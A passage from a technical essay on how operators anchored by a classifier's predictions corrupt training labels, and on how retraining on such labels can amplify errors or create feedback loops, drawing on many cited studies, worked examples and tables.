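In the running example, operators see 2,000 routed cases a week, and the prediction is wrong for 600 of them. Suppose there are two classes and operators who judge for themselves err 15% of the time, whatever the prediction. Now suppose they accept half of the predictions without thinking and judge only the other half themselves.

| | All cases judged independently | Half accepted without thinking |
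|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions confirmed | 90 | 345 |
| Right predictions changed | 210 | 105 |
| Wrong labels in total | 300 | 450 |
| All predictions confirmed | 1,280 | 1,640 |
| Share of confirmed predictions that are wrong | 7% | 21% |

The number of wrong labels rises by half, but the number that repeat the classifier's own mistakes nearly quadruples. Unlike independent errors, these won't cancel out in training. An operator's confirmation also reduces the chance that a routed prediction is wrong from 30% to 7% if the operator judged it independently, but only to 21% if the operator was anchored by the classifier's answer.

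Anchoring isn't always harmful. If operators accept a share a of predictions without thinking, their error rate is

$$a\,m + (1 - a)\,h$$

where m is the classifier's error rate on those cases and h is the operators' own. Anchoring therefore reduces errors when the classifier is better than the operators, which is less likely in a queue of its weakest cases.

### Good suggestions and bad ones

In the German study, where the suggestions were good, Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 social-science students to sort tweets by whether they supported, rejected or merely mentioned government measures against Covid-19, or were unrelated to them. Seven students saw no suggestions. Seven saw suggestions from a static model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The last seven saw the static model's suggestions in the first round, but in the second each student had a personal model, which the software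 retrained on that student's labels after every ten tweets. Each round contained 70 new tweets and 30 control tweets with expert labels.

| Suggestions | Accuracy on control tweets | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Suggestions accepted in rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 0.48 | – |
| Static | 91% | 0.78 | 73%, 72% |
| Updated in round 2 | 83% | 0.65 | 68%, 69% |

The gain in accuracy is probably inflated. The control tweets were among the 200 that the experts had labelled to train the model, and its suggestions for them matched the experts' labels at least 94% of the time. On tweets held out of training, the model was right only 68% of the time. The new tweets had no expert labels, so the acceptance rates don't show how many wrong suggestions the students accepted.

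They certainly didn't accept everything. The students with static suggestions changed "comment" to "unrelated" 99 times. One such tweet was about a protective suit that Naomi Campbell wore on a trip, and the word "measures" had apparently misled the model. They also changed 101 "support" suggestions to "comment" or "unrelated". (Beck, Lee and colleagues did exclude one student from the third group, who had accepted nearly every suggestion in under a second.)

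Updating the suggestions made no clear difference on average. The third group was less accurate than the second, but this was already true in the first round (84% against 90%), when both saw static suggestions. But individual students differed. One accepted fewer suggestions as the personal model adapted, while another, whose model changed less, accepted the most. Seventy new tweets per student also gave a feedback loop little time to develop.

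In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found that a model's suggestions had a much stronger influence on people's labels. They had crowd workers tag 200 excerpts from conversations about Covid-19 in New York, choosing from 20 themes. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the crowd chose 40% of the tags that the language model GPT-4 had proposed. When the workers could see GPT-4's proposals, they chose 81–87%, depending on the display. The number of excerpts tagged "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. The suggestions didn't save time, although workers who saw them also had to answer an extra question about their quality.

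Labels from people who have all seen the same suggestion are not independent. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging*, specialists agreed with one another much more when they corrected outlines drawn by AI than when they drew their own, and 90% of the lesions in the corrected images came directly from the AI. The specialists may have agreed because the AI's outlines were good, but their agreement alone can't establish that.

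The New York themes are open to interpretation, so many of the accepted tags may have been reasonable. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with definite answers. The researchers planted errors in figures that AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables, then asked 2,784 people to check the figures. People caught a mistyped number 82% of the time, and a number from the wrong year or emissions category about 77% of the time. They caught an error only 31% of the time when spotting it required applying the definitions in the instructions. Everyone saw suggestions, so some of these misses may reflect the difficulty of the tables rather than anchoring.

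Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, presumably because confirming was less work. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy hardly differed. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it.

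### Experts and lopsided errors

Expertise reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, the same 30% as in the running example. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

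The effect was smaller in an experiment with a working AI model. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the model's estimate on screen. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit. But in practice, it often matters whether the figure is above 25%, the minimum for a certain genetic test. The experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Some of the switches may have been ordinary inconsistency after two weeks. Still, numerical labels can become more accurate on average even when many of the changes in class are from right to wrong.

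Anchoring can also be stronger for one kind of error than another. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that deserved either 8 or 2 out of 10, with a proposed mark of 5. They told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. When the proposed mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI gave marks 22% further from the fair one than teachers who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too high, the stated source made no significant difference. Operators who behaved like this would miss one type of classifier error more often than the other, which can shift the next model's decision boundary.

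The influence can continue after the suggestions stop. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people sorted patterns of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice about one type of pattern close to the boundary. People with this advice misclassified about a third of those patterns, compared with 4% for people working alone. After the researchers removed the AI, people who had used it still got 24% of them wrong, or 15% if they had been told that it could make mistakes, compared with 6% for people who had never had it.

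Model errors can also reach the training data when the official screen shows no prediction, if labellers use AI on their own. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors hired for their human judgement have lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

### Error amplification

When operators confirm a model's wrong predictions and those labels enter the training set, the next model learns to repeat the mistakes, which operators may confirm again. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this loop for a hospital in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*. If clinicians always adopted the model's prediction, the false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that the model calls positive) rose uncontrollably with successive updates.

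Their follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), gives the problem its name. Error amplification is the deterioration of a model caused by updating it with data that its own predictions have corrupted. Let y be the true label and ŷ the recorded one. The simulation follows this rule:

$$\hat y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } y = 0,\ \text{the model predicts 1, and } z = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

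The variable z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, where p is the chance that a false positive ends up as the recorded label. Here only false positives can corrupt a label, though the argument works equally well for false negatives.

Most of the experiments set p = 1, the worst case, in which every false positive becomes a label. They therefore simulate full reliance on the model and do not measure how operators behave. Experiments with real people suggest that p varies widely. In the emissions task, between 18% and 69% of planted errors went uncorrected, depending on their type. In the worked example above, p is 15% for independent operators and 58% for anchored ones, counting errors in both directions.

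Adam and colleagues used three datasets. The main one, MIMIC-IV, contains about 31,000 samples from intensive care in Boston, and the task was to predict whether a patient would die within 48 hours. They first trained the models on data from 1996–1998. They then updated the models on each subsequent year's data, with its corrupted labels, and tested them on the next year's data. The other two tasks were to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (49,000 people) and whether a borrower is a bad credit risk (1,000 people). The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

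### What speeds up the decline and what slows it

The cut-off between positive and negative predictions, which is separate from the review threshold, makes a large difference. Choosing the cut-off with the best initial F1 gave false positive rates of 19% on the hospital data, 12% on income and 36% on credit. On the hospital data, a stricter cut-off with a false positive rate of 9% had a slightly worse F1 at first, but fewer labels flipped, and from about 2002 the model had a better AUC than the one tuned for F1. Adam and colleagues recommend simulating several updates on validation data and picking the cut-off with the best average result.

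No false positive rate is safe for every dataset, because the damage depends on how common negatives are. A 1% rate corrupts 0.99% of all labels if 99% of items are negative, but only 0.01% if 1% of items are negative.

Flexible models declined faster when the false positive rate was 20%. A network with four hidden layers deteriorated much more than logistic regression, even though it was better on clean labels once it had enough data. The network could fit the flipped labels more closely. At a rate of 10%, flexibility made no clear difference. Dropout (switching off random units during training) and weight decay (penalising large weights), two standard ways of restraining a network, both reduced the decline substantially.

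Keeping old data also helps, as long as it is clean. Suppose 5% of the labels in a new batch of 10,000 are corrupted. If the company adds the batch to 30,000 clean older examples, only 1.25% of the training set is corrupted. If it trains on the new batch alone, the figure is 5%. In the simulations, updating more often did no additional harm when training used all the accumulated data, but it made the decline significantly worse when training used only a sliding window of recent data. However, old examples may no longer resemble current ones.

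It would be simpler to find the flipped labels and remove them, but this worked badly. Adam and colleagues tested three methods:

- Leave-one-out validation retrains the model without a given example and checks whether its validation loss improves.
- Data Shapley estimates the average effect of an example across many different subsets of the training data.
- The simplest method drops examples on which the model had low confidence.

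On the income data, all three found randomly flipped labels better than chance, but had more trouble with labels flipped by the model's own errors. On the credit data, none found labels flipped by the model's errors better than chance. A likely reason is that a randomly flipped label contradicts the labels of similar items, while one flipped by the model's errors matches what the model already tends to predict.

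Leaving out every new example that the model had predicted to be positive was cruder but more effective on the hospital data, though it also discards the model's correct positive predictions. A less wasteful option is to account for the expected flipping during training, using the earlier formula for $\tilde p$ with α = 0 and β equal to the false positive rate. This made the model more stable on the hospital data and, to a lesser extent, on the income data.

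The most relevant result for a review queue is that which errors get corrected affects how much the model declines. One model had a false positive rate of 20%, and the simulation corrected half of its false positives at random (p = 0.5). Another had a stricter cut-off, which gave a false positive rate of 10%, and received no corrections. Both began with about the same number of flipped labels, but the first declined considerably less. A stricter cut-off removes only the errors closest to it and leaves the most confident ones, whereas random correction removes some of the confident ones too.

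If operators review only low-confidence cases, the model's confident errors also go uncorrected, which is another reason to show operators some confident predictions. However, the simulated corrections were always right. Operators anchored on the model's predictions would correct fewer errors, perhaps fewest where the error looks convincing.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Whether two listings are duplicates doesn't depend on what the classifier predicts. If an operator confirms a wrong prediction, a more careful colleague can still find the right label. In the hospital example, the model's error can change the outcome itself. If a false alarm leads doctors to stop treating a patient, who then dies, "died" is an accurate record, and no later review can reveal whether the patient would have lived.

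A correct warning can change the outcome too, and then the label makes the model look wrong. Adam and colleagues exclude this from error amplification because it needs other remedies. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of influenza. A risk assessment persuades people to get vaccinated, so fewer fall ill. A new model trained on that year's data then predicts a low risk, which implies that vaccination is unnecessary.

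This can make successive models alternate between high and low scores. As a hypothetical example, suppose a group of patients has a 60% risk of an emergency without treatment and a 20% risk with it, and staff treat anyone who scores above 50%. The first model correctly gives these patients a score of 60%, so staff treat them and only 20% have an emergency. The second model learns a risk of 20% from that data, so staff stop treating them. The risk returns to 60%, the third model learns that, and the cycle repeats. Each model accurately describes its training data, but every second one leaves the patients untreated.

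The result is less dramatic if staff respond gradually. Suppose the risk after treatment is 0.6 − 0.5s, where s is the score. Successive models then give scores of 60%, 30%, 45% and 37.5%, and approach 40%, the only score that equals the risk after the treatment it prompts. Liley and colleagues prove that scores settle like this if the response is gentle enough, and swing between two values if it is too steep. Their analysis assumes that each model trains only on the latest round of data. Even a stable score doesn't necessarily direct treatment to the patients who would benefit most.

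*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, a 2025 poster from Toronto by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, helps gauge the size of this effect for one deployed model. Since October 2020, CHARTwatch has been warning staff at St. Michael's Hospital about patients at risk of deteriorating. The poster examined 100 consecutive alerts using clinician surveys and patients' charts. The clinicians had already expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34, so they were far from relying on the model completely.

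The researchers then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how often an alert prevents a bad outcome. The lowest rate they tried, 10%, was the closest to what they had observed. They estimate that each retraining of CHARTwatch would lower its AUC by less than 2%, though the losses would add up. A single retraining may therefore be worth the loss if the model is outdated, but routine retraining needs more care.

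Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to remove patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate from the training data, because the alert may have saved them. But this group also contains all the false alarms, so removing it takes away the examples that could train the model to raise fewer of them.

Liley and colleagues suggest a cleaner solution, which is to calculate no score for a random group of patients and train the next model on them. These patients' outcomes show the risk without the model's influence. But they lose any benefit from the warnings, which may be hard to justify if the warnings save lives.

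### Asking for the judgement first

Ordinary classification labels don't raise this ethical problem, and the direct remedy for anchoring is to have the operator enter a class before the prediction appears. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this order on trainee teachers, who read about classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise the answer, while another saw the advice from the start.

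| Final answers | Judgement first | Advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right, after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right, after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

The difference after good advice was not statistically significant, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss. Judging first protected participants only partly, since they still changed a right answer to a wrong one in 10.3% of cases when the advice was misleading. When the advice was good, they changed a wrong answer to a right one in 19.5% of cases.

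These figures are a reason to store both answers. If 30% of the advice were misleading, like the predictions in the running example, such changes would help in about 14% of cases and harm in about 3%. The final answers could well be more accurate overall, and a company might prefer to give customers those. But only the first answer is independent of the current prediction, and a team that overwrites it can no longer tell which labels the classifier influenced.

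*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project in which annotators label each text on their own, and an expert then reviews disagreements between their labels and a language model's. The comparison turned up some labels that the annotators had overlooked, so the project still benefited from the model's output despite withholding it at first.

The remedy doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that making people commit to an answer first reduces overreliance more dependably than explaining the AI's reasoning. But it also cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of psychiatric violence, in which three methods of forcing people to think for themselves failed to reduce bias. An operator who has learned the classifier's errors over months may also keep making them when its predictions are hidden, as the experiment with dark and light cells suggests.

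The main drawback of hiding good suggestions from every operator is that the work takes longer, and it can also become less accurate. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a trial in which staff searching clinical notes for side effects took a median of 428 seconds per note by hand and 242 with AI, and were more accurate with AI.

A company can limit the disadvantages of hiding predictions by doing so for only some cases. Adam and colleagues propose recording clinicians' opinions before and after they see the prediction for a random fraction of patients, and leaving cases with unreliable predictions out of the update. Without a comparison like this, a team can't know how often its operators confirm errors. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system for finding lesions in retinal images in which clinicians always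 start from the AI's markings. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet studied how often they confirm false ones.

In the running example, the company could hide the prediction for 200 of its 2,000 routed cases, chosen at random. If those cases took 77% longer, as the clinical notes did, the operators' total workload would rise by about 8%. Independent operators would choose the predicted class 64% of the time, and anchored ones 82%. With 200 hidden cases, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the company could detect this 18-point gap within a week.

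## What happens over many rounds of retraining

In the running example, each week adds 10,000 labels to the company's data, and 5% of them are wrong: 300 operator labels and 200 pseudo-labels. Suppose the company began with 50,000 clean labels. If it keeps everything, the share of wrong labels after t weeks is

$$\frac{500t}{50{,}000 + 10{,}000t} = 5\% \times \frac{t}{t+5}$$

The share of wrong labels in the training set reaches 2.5% after five weeks, 3.3% after ten and 4.6% after a year. If the company keeps only the newest 50,000 labels, the last of the original clean labels drops out in the fifth week, and 5% of the training set is wrong from then on. Discarding old data makes the damage happen sooner, as it did in the simulations by Adam and colleagues, but the share approaches 5% either way.

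It stops there only because the calculation assumes the weekly error rate stays at 5%. Two of those five percentage points come from the classifier's own confident mistakes, and a model trained on worse labels may make more of them.

### Letting the model respond to its labels

To include this effect, assume that every percentage point of wrong labels in the training set adds k points to the classifier's error rate on accepted cases, which is 2.5% with clean labels. Operators still see 20% of the items and get 15% of those wrong. The company retrains every five weeks on the newest 50,000 labels, so each training set consists entirely of labels produced with the previous model. If $c_n$ is the error rate on accepted cases after n rounds, then

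$$c_{n+1} = 2.5\% + k\,(3\% + 0.8\,c_n)$$

The expression in brackets is the share of wrong labels in the new training set.

| Round | Error on accepted cases, k = 0.5 | Wrong labels produced | Error on accepted cases, k = 1.5 | Wrong labels produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 7.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 7.8% | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 8.1% | 29.8% | 26.8% |
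| 4 | 6.6% | 8.2% | 42.8% | 37.2% |
| Limit | 6.7% | 8.3% | none | none |

One extra point of error on accepted cases puts 0.8 points of wrong labels into the next training set. If each point of wrong labels adds k points of error to the next model, that model's error rises by 0.8k points. If k is below 1.25, 0.8k is less than 1, so each increase is smaller than the one before and the error rate settles. If k is above 1.25, the increases grow with each round.

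Both values of k are invented, but earlier results give an idea of the range. Random errors cancel out if there is enough data, so k can be close to 0. In Diochnos's example of clustered errors, changing just over 5% of the labels made the classifier wrong on 10% of items, so k is about 2. The straight-line assumption can't hold for long in the worsening case, so the later figures for that case show only the direction of change.

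Even if operators never made a mistake, the error rate on accepted cases in that case would still rise from 2.5% to 5.5%, 9.1% and then 13.4%, because the feedback comes through the cases they don't see. Keeping clean data helps more than improving the operators. If the company always trained on its 50,000 starting labels plus the newest 50,000, the error rate would settle at 11.9%. If it kept all its labels, the rate would be 13% after four rounds instead of 43%, but it would keep rising and reach about 21% after ten.

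### Fresh labels and old ones

Most of the theory on repeated retraining concerns generative models, which produce text or images and may later train on their own output. *Position* (2025) summarises proofs that the error grows without limit if each model trains only on the previous model's output, but not if the data accumulate. When data accumulate but each model trains on only a sample of them, test loss appears to level off, though nobody had proved this. *Context Collapse* (2026) strengthens the result for linear regression by showing that, with probability one, the error diverges when new data replace old and does not diverge when all the data are kept.

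Companies that review cases also get fresh human labels in each round. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, work out exactly what such a supply does for a very simple model, which estimates how often each of several categories occurs. In round t it trains on $n_t$ observations. A share $\alpha_t$ of them comes from the real world and the rest from the previous model. If $E_t$ is the expected squared error after round t, then

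$$E_t = \frac{1}{n_t}\left[\,n_0 E_0 + (n_t - 1)(1-\alpha_t)^2 E_{t-1}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is new sampling error and the second is what remains of the old error. If the number of observations and the real share stay constant, and there are many observations, the error levels off at about

$$\frac{E_0}{1-(1-\alpha)^2}$$

If half of the data is real, the error is 1.3 times the first model's. If 20% is real, which is the operators' share in the running example, it is 2.8 times, and at 5% it is about 10 times. With no real data, the error rises to n times its starting value. But if the training set keeps growing every round, the error falls to zero for any constant real share, however small.

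That last result is less reassuring for a review queue than it sounds. Bakshi and Chakraborty's fresh observations are correct and drawn at random, while operators label only uncertain items and get some of them wrong. The errors in their model are also sampling errors, which a larger sample removes, unlike a classifier's consistent mistakes. (This is the same gap that undid the bias bound of Taori and Hashimoto.)

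### Improvement, plateau and decline in experiments

Repeated retraining can also improve a model. In *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier work on retraining with predicted labels from one round to many. They randomly flipped 45% of the labels in two image datasets, one of chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, the other of pho and ramen. They then retrained a simple classifier ten times in each of three ways: on its predictions alone, on only the items where the prediction matched the original label, or on a mixture of the predictions and original labels, weighted by their estimated reliability.

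| | Start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, predictions only | 64.6% | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| X-rays, matching items only | 64.6% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| X-rays, weighted mixture | 64.6% | 65.1% | 71.4% |
| Noodles, predictions only | 58.1% | 61.3% | 62.6% |
| Noodles, matching items only | 58.1% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Noodles, weighted mixture | 58.1% | 60.5% | 76.6% |

The two simpler methods made about 70–80% of their total gain in the first round and improved little after that. The mixture improved slowly at first but ended highest. These results are averages of three runs that differed by several points, so only the largest gaps between methods are meaningful.

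Javanmard and colleagues explain why the gains run out. They describe a model by a single number η, which is larger for more accurate models, and show that each round of the weighted method changes it by a fixed rule, $\eta_{t+1}^2 = F(\eta_t^2)$. The function F never decreases and has at least one fixed point, a value that it leaves unchanged. A model that starts below the lowest fixed point improves towards it, while one that starts too high gets worse. Retraining can therefore help a poor model and harm a good one, even with the best possible mixture of labels. The result covers linear models with two classes and random errors. A company's classifier that is already right 92% of the time may well be accurate enough for retraining to harm it.

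A model can also stop improving because its confident predictions add little new information. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), between 94.6% and 97.7% of the accepted pseudo-labels were correct, but training on them brought limited gains. The paper attributes this more to the labels' low information content than to their errors.

Accuracy tends to fall later in retraining, sometimes after first improving. *SemiNovo* (2026) describes this in a model that predicts the sequences of protein fragments from laboratory measurements. Accuracy rose at first as the model trained on its own confident predictions, then fell from about the midpoint of training, while the number of predictions confident enough to use kept growing. In *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026), three rounds of refinement lowered the accuracy of the pseudo-labels on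 one image dataset from 93.4% to 92.5% in one setting and from 86.8% to 85.7% in another, but that dataset was an exception.

In a harsher test, Zhang (2026, *Silent Collapse*) trained an image classifier on 5,000 correctly labelled pictures, then for 25 rounds mostly on its own predictions, which Zhang sharpened to make them more confident. Its accuracy peaked early and then declined, and the entropy of its predictions fell before the accuracy did. This is close to a worst case, because no operator corrected anything and no new pictures came in.

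Zhang tested recovery only on a small language model trained on stories it had generated. The test measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Rounds before repair | Short repair, 0.5% real text | Repair four times as long, 10% real text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.9 | 41.4 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 36.9 |
| 6 | 92.0 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 123.9 | 38.8 |

Adding a small amount of real data worked much less well after eight rounds of retraining than after two, while adding a large amount worked about equally well throughout. This is a single run, but it suggests that a damaged model can be repaired and that the repair takes more real data the longer it is delayed.

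### How retraining changes the queue

Retraining changes the classifier's scores as well as its predictions, so it also changes which cases reach an operator in the next round.

Suppose operators split 60 to 40 on whether a renamed restaurant is a duplicate. A model that learns this accurately will give such pairs a score of about 0.60, below the review threshold of 0.80. The pairs return to the queue every week, and the operators keep disagreeing. Contradictory labels can also send clearer cases to review, because random errors lower the classifier's confidence in them.

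*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured this drop in confidence by adding wrong labels to a model's training data. With the original labels, average confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy. It was 4.6 points below accuracy with 10% of labels wrong at random, 12.3 points below with 20%, and 24.3 points below with 40%. When 20% of labels were instead swapped between easily confused options, it was 7.2 points below. Each condition was run only once, and the wrong labels were also in the data used to adjust the scores, which may account for part of the drop.

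If all the operators make the same mistake, their labels don't contradict each other, so the score isn't lowered. Suppose they always label renamed restaurants "different" when the company's rule makes them duplicates. The next model will learn "different" with a score near 1, the pairs will leave the queue, and nobody will see the error again. Pseudo-labels also push scores towards 0 or 1, as in the earlier nurse example. This is an inference, since none of these experiments followed a real review queue. But *SemiNovo*'s model did accept more and more of its own predictions while its accuracy fell.

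With a fixed review threshold, these shifts would change the earlier calculation. The error rate settles if k(1 − r) < 1, where r is the share of cases routed to operators. If contradictory labels raised that share from 20% to 40%, the worsening case with k = 1.5 would become stable, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, but operators would have twice as much work. If shared mistakes lowered it to 10%, a case with k = 1.2 would go from just stable (0.96) to just unstable (1.08). A shrinking review queue can be a sign of progress, but it can also mean that the classifier no longer routes cases it gets wrong.

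### Five simulated users

In *Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020), Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues at the bank JPMorgan simulated the whole retraining loop over several rounds, with some unreliable people giving feedback. They had in mind a team whose members each handle different documents, so only one person comments on each document and a majority vote is impossible.

They used two text datasets. One contained 2,335 emails from four newsgroups, on medicine, computer graphics, the Middle East and space. The other contained 6,103 Reuters news articles in ten categories, almost half of them about company earnings. Each trial went as follows:

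1. Shuffle the documents and divide them into ten equal parts.
2. Train a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word frequencies, on the first part with its true labels.
3. Have the classifier label the next part, and record its F1 score against the truth.
4. Send each document in that part to one of five simulated users, chosen at random, who returns a label.
5. Decide which users to believe, continue training on their labels, and go back to step 3 with the next part.

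A reliable user always gives the true label. A noisy user picks a label at random. A confused user follows a fixed mistaken rule. On the newsgroups, for example, this user labelled the medical emails "graphics" and the space emails "Middle East", and got the other two classes right.

Lockhart and colleagues compared three ways of carrying out step 5. The first used every user's labels. The second used only the labels of users known to be reliable, which gives the best possible result. The third gave each user a trust score, the share of their labels that had matched the classifier's, and ignored labels from users with low scores. They repeated each trial 100 times and published the F1 scores as curves.

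| Users | Trusting everyone | Filtering by trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, 1 noisy of 5 | Nearly as good as knowing who is reliable | Little left to gain |
| Newsgroups, 4 noisy of 5 | Somewhat worse, with more very bad trials | A very slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Reuters, 4 noisy of 5 | Substantially worse | A clear gain from the sixth to the eighth stage |
| Newsgroups, 1 confused of 5 | Substantially worse | Better, but short of the best possible |
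| Reuters, 1 confused of 5 | Substantially worse | Reached the best possible |

One confused user did far more damage than one noisy user, and the number of wrong labels can't explain the difference. On the newsgroups, each user supplies a fifth of the labels. The noisy user is wrong 75% of the time, which makes about 15% of all labels wrong. The confused user is wrong on about half of the emails, which makes only about 10% of all labels wrong. But the confused user's errors are consistent, while the noisy user's are spread over all the classes. Even with four noisy users out of five, when 60% of the labels are wrong, the true class is still the most common label for each kind of email, at 40% against 20% for each of the others.

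### A trust score that rewards agreement

One weakness of the filter is that it measures users against the classifier they are supposed to correct. In some of Lockhart and colleagues' newsgroup trials, early mistakes by the classifier lowered a reliable user's score, the filter then ignored that user, and the misjudgement persisted through later stages. Occasionally the filter did worse than trusting every user.

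Rough arithmetic suggests why this happened on the newsgroups and not on Reuters. In the confused-user trials, the filter accepted anyone whose score was above the team's average. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time in every class, so that reliable users agree with it on 80% of documents. On the newsgroups, the confused user would agree on about 43%, which gives a team average of 73%. Each user sees only about 47 emails per stage, so a reliable user's score has a standard error of about 6 points and can easily fall below the average by chance. On Reuters, the confused user would agree on only about 11%, which gives a team average of 66%. With 122 articles per user, the standard error would be under 4 points, so a reliable user would almost never score below the average.

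For the trials with noisy users, Lockhart and colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 0.3 instead, and found it better to trust everyone for the first three stages. The averaging rule would reject some users even if all of them were excellent, because somebody is nearly always below average. A fixed cut-off avoids this problem.

The problem becomes much worse in a review queue, where the classifier is wrong on 30% of the cases. An operator who never makes a mistake agrees with it 70% of the time. An operator who clicks "confirm" on everything agrees 100% of the time. In a team with four perfect operators and one of these, the average trust score is 76%. The filter would ignore all four perfect operators and train only on the labels of the fifth, which are the classifier's own predictions with 30% of them wrong. Lockhart and colleagues' users couldn't behave like this, because the simulation gave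 them the true label to work from and never showed them the prediction. Their filter suits a classifier that is usually right on the cases people check, and works against the people who correct it when it isn't. (Other ways of weighting operators don't depend on the classifier's opinion.)

### Errors that vanish or spread

A more abstract account of the long run comes from Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*. They treat the whole cycle of sampling data, training a model, making predictions and mixing those predictions back into the data as one step. That step turns the current probability distribution of the data, $f_t$, into the next one:

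$$f_{t+1} = D_t(f_t)$$

The step $D_t$ can be random and can change from round to round. It only has to turn one valid distribution into another. For supervised learning, Veprikov and colleagues apply this to the model's errors, which are the differences between the recorded values and the predictions.

Their main theorem assumes that the distribution of errors always fits under a curve of a certain shape. With a single numerical error x, the condition is

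$$f_t(x) \le \psi_t\,|g(\psi_t x)|$$

Here g is a fixed function with a finite area under it, and $\psi_t$ is a number that sets the curve's height and width. If $\psi_t$ grows without limit, the curve becomes taller and narrower around zero, and the errors shrink to nothing. If $\psi_t$ falls to zero, the curve becomes low and wide, and the errors spread without bound. If $\psi_t$ settles at a positive value, the theorem implies neither outcome, and in the simplest version of the model the distribution stops changing.

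When the errors shrink to zero, the model may still be wrong about the world, because the records it is compared with contain its own predictions. If every recorded value is a prediction, the model matches its data perfectly however inaccurate it is. Veprikov and colleagues classify this regime as a feedback loop that distorts the data, and the other regime as error amplification.

They tested the theory with linear regression on two artificial datasets of 2,000 items each, one with a linear relationship and one without. Usage is the probability that a prediction, rather than the true value, goes into the record. Users don't follow predictions exactly, so the recorded value is the prediction plus random noise, and a parameter called adherence multiplies the variance of that noise. (Despite the name, a higher value means that users follow the prediction less closely.)

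| Usage | Adherence | Errors relative to the recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Shrink towards zero |
| 100% | 3 | Spread |
| 10% | 0.9 | Stay almost the same |

With full usage, each complete replacement of the data multiplies the variance of the noise by roughly the adherence value, so errors shrink when adherence is below 1 and spread when it is above 1. Most of the tested combinations drifted towards one of these two outcomes, whether the data was a moving window that took in new items or one fixed set whose items were repeatedly replaced.

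Veprikov and colleagues list three limits of their work: artificial data, linear models, and users whose habits never change. The second regime also can't be taken literally for a classifier, since an error rate can't exceed 100%. The stable case in the table at the start of this section fits neither regime. Its error rate settles at 6.7% because operators and pseudo-labels add new mistakes at a steady rate. The warning about the first regime does apply to classifiers, because a classifier tested against its own accepted predictions will seem to improve as more of those predictions feed back into its training data.

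### The loop or the world

A classifier can decline over a year of retraining because the listings have changed, and the company may mistakenly blame the operators' labels. In the study by Azizi and colleagues, firmware updates altered the network traffic. The classifier would have declined even without a retraining loop, and retraining corrected the problem.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes exogenous changes, which come from outside, from endogenous changes, which result from using the model. An ageing population is an exogenous change, because it alters a hospital's patients whatever the software predicts. If a model directs patients to different clinics, the resulting change in who arrives at each one is endogenous. Corrupted labels can also make a classifier worse, even when nothing in the world has changed.

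Retraining creates a feedback loop through the training data only if the system's decisions affect which examples enter the data, according to Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. A lender that learns about repayment only from the people it approved has such a loop, but a company that labelled a random sample each week, regardless of the scores, and trained only on that sample would not have one. They also find that feedback loops can reduce or reinforce bias.

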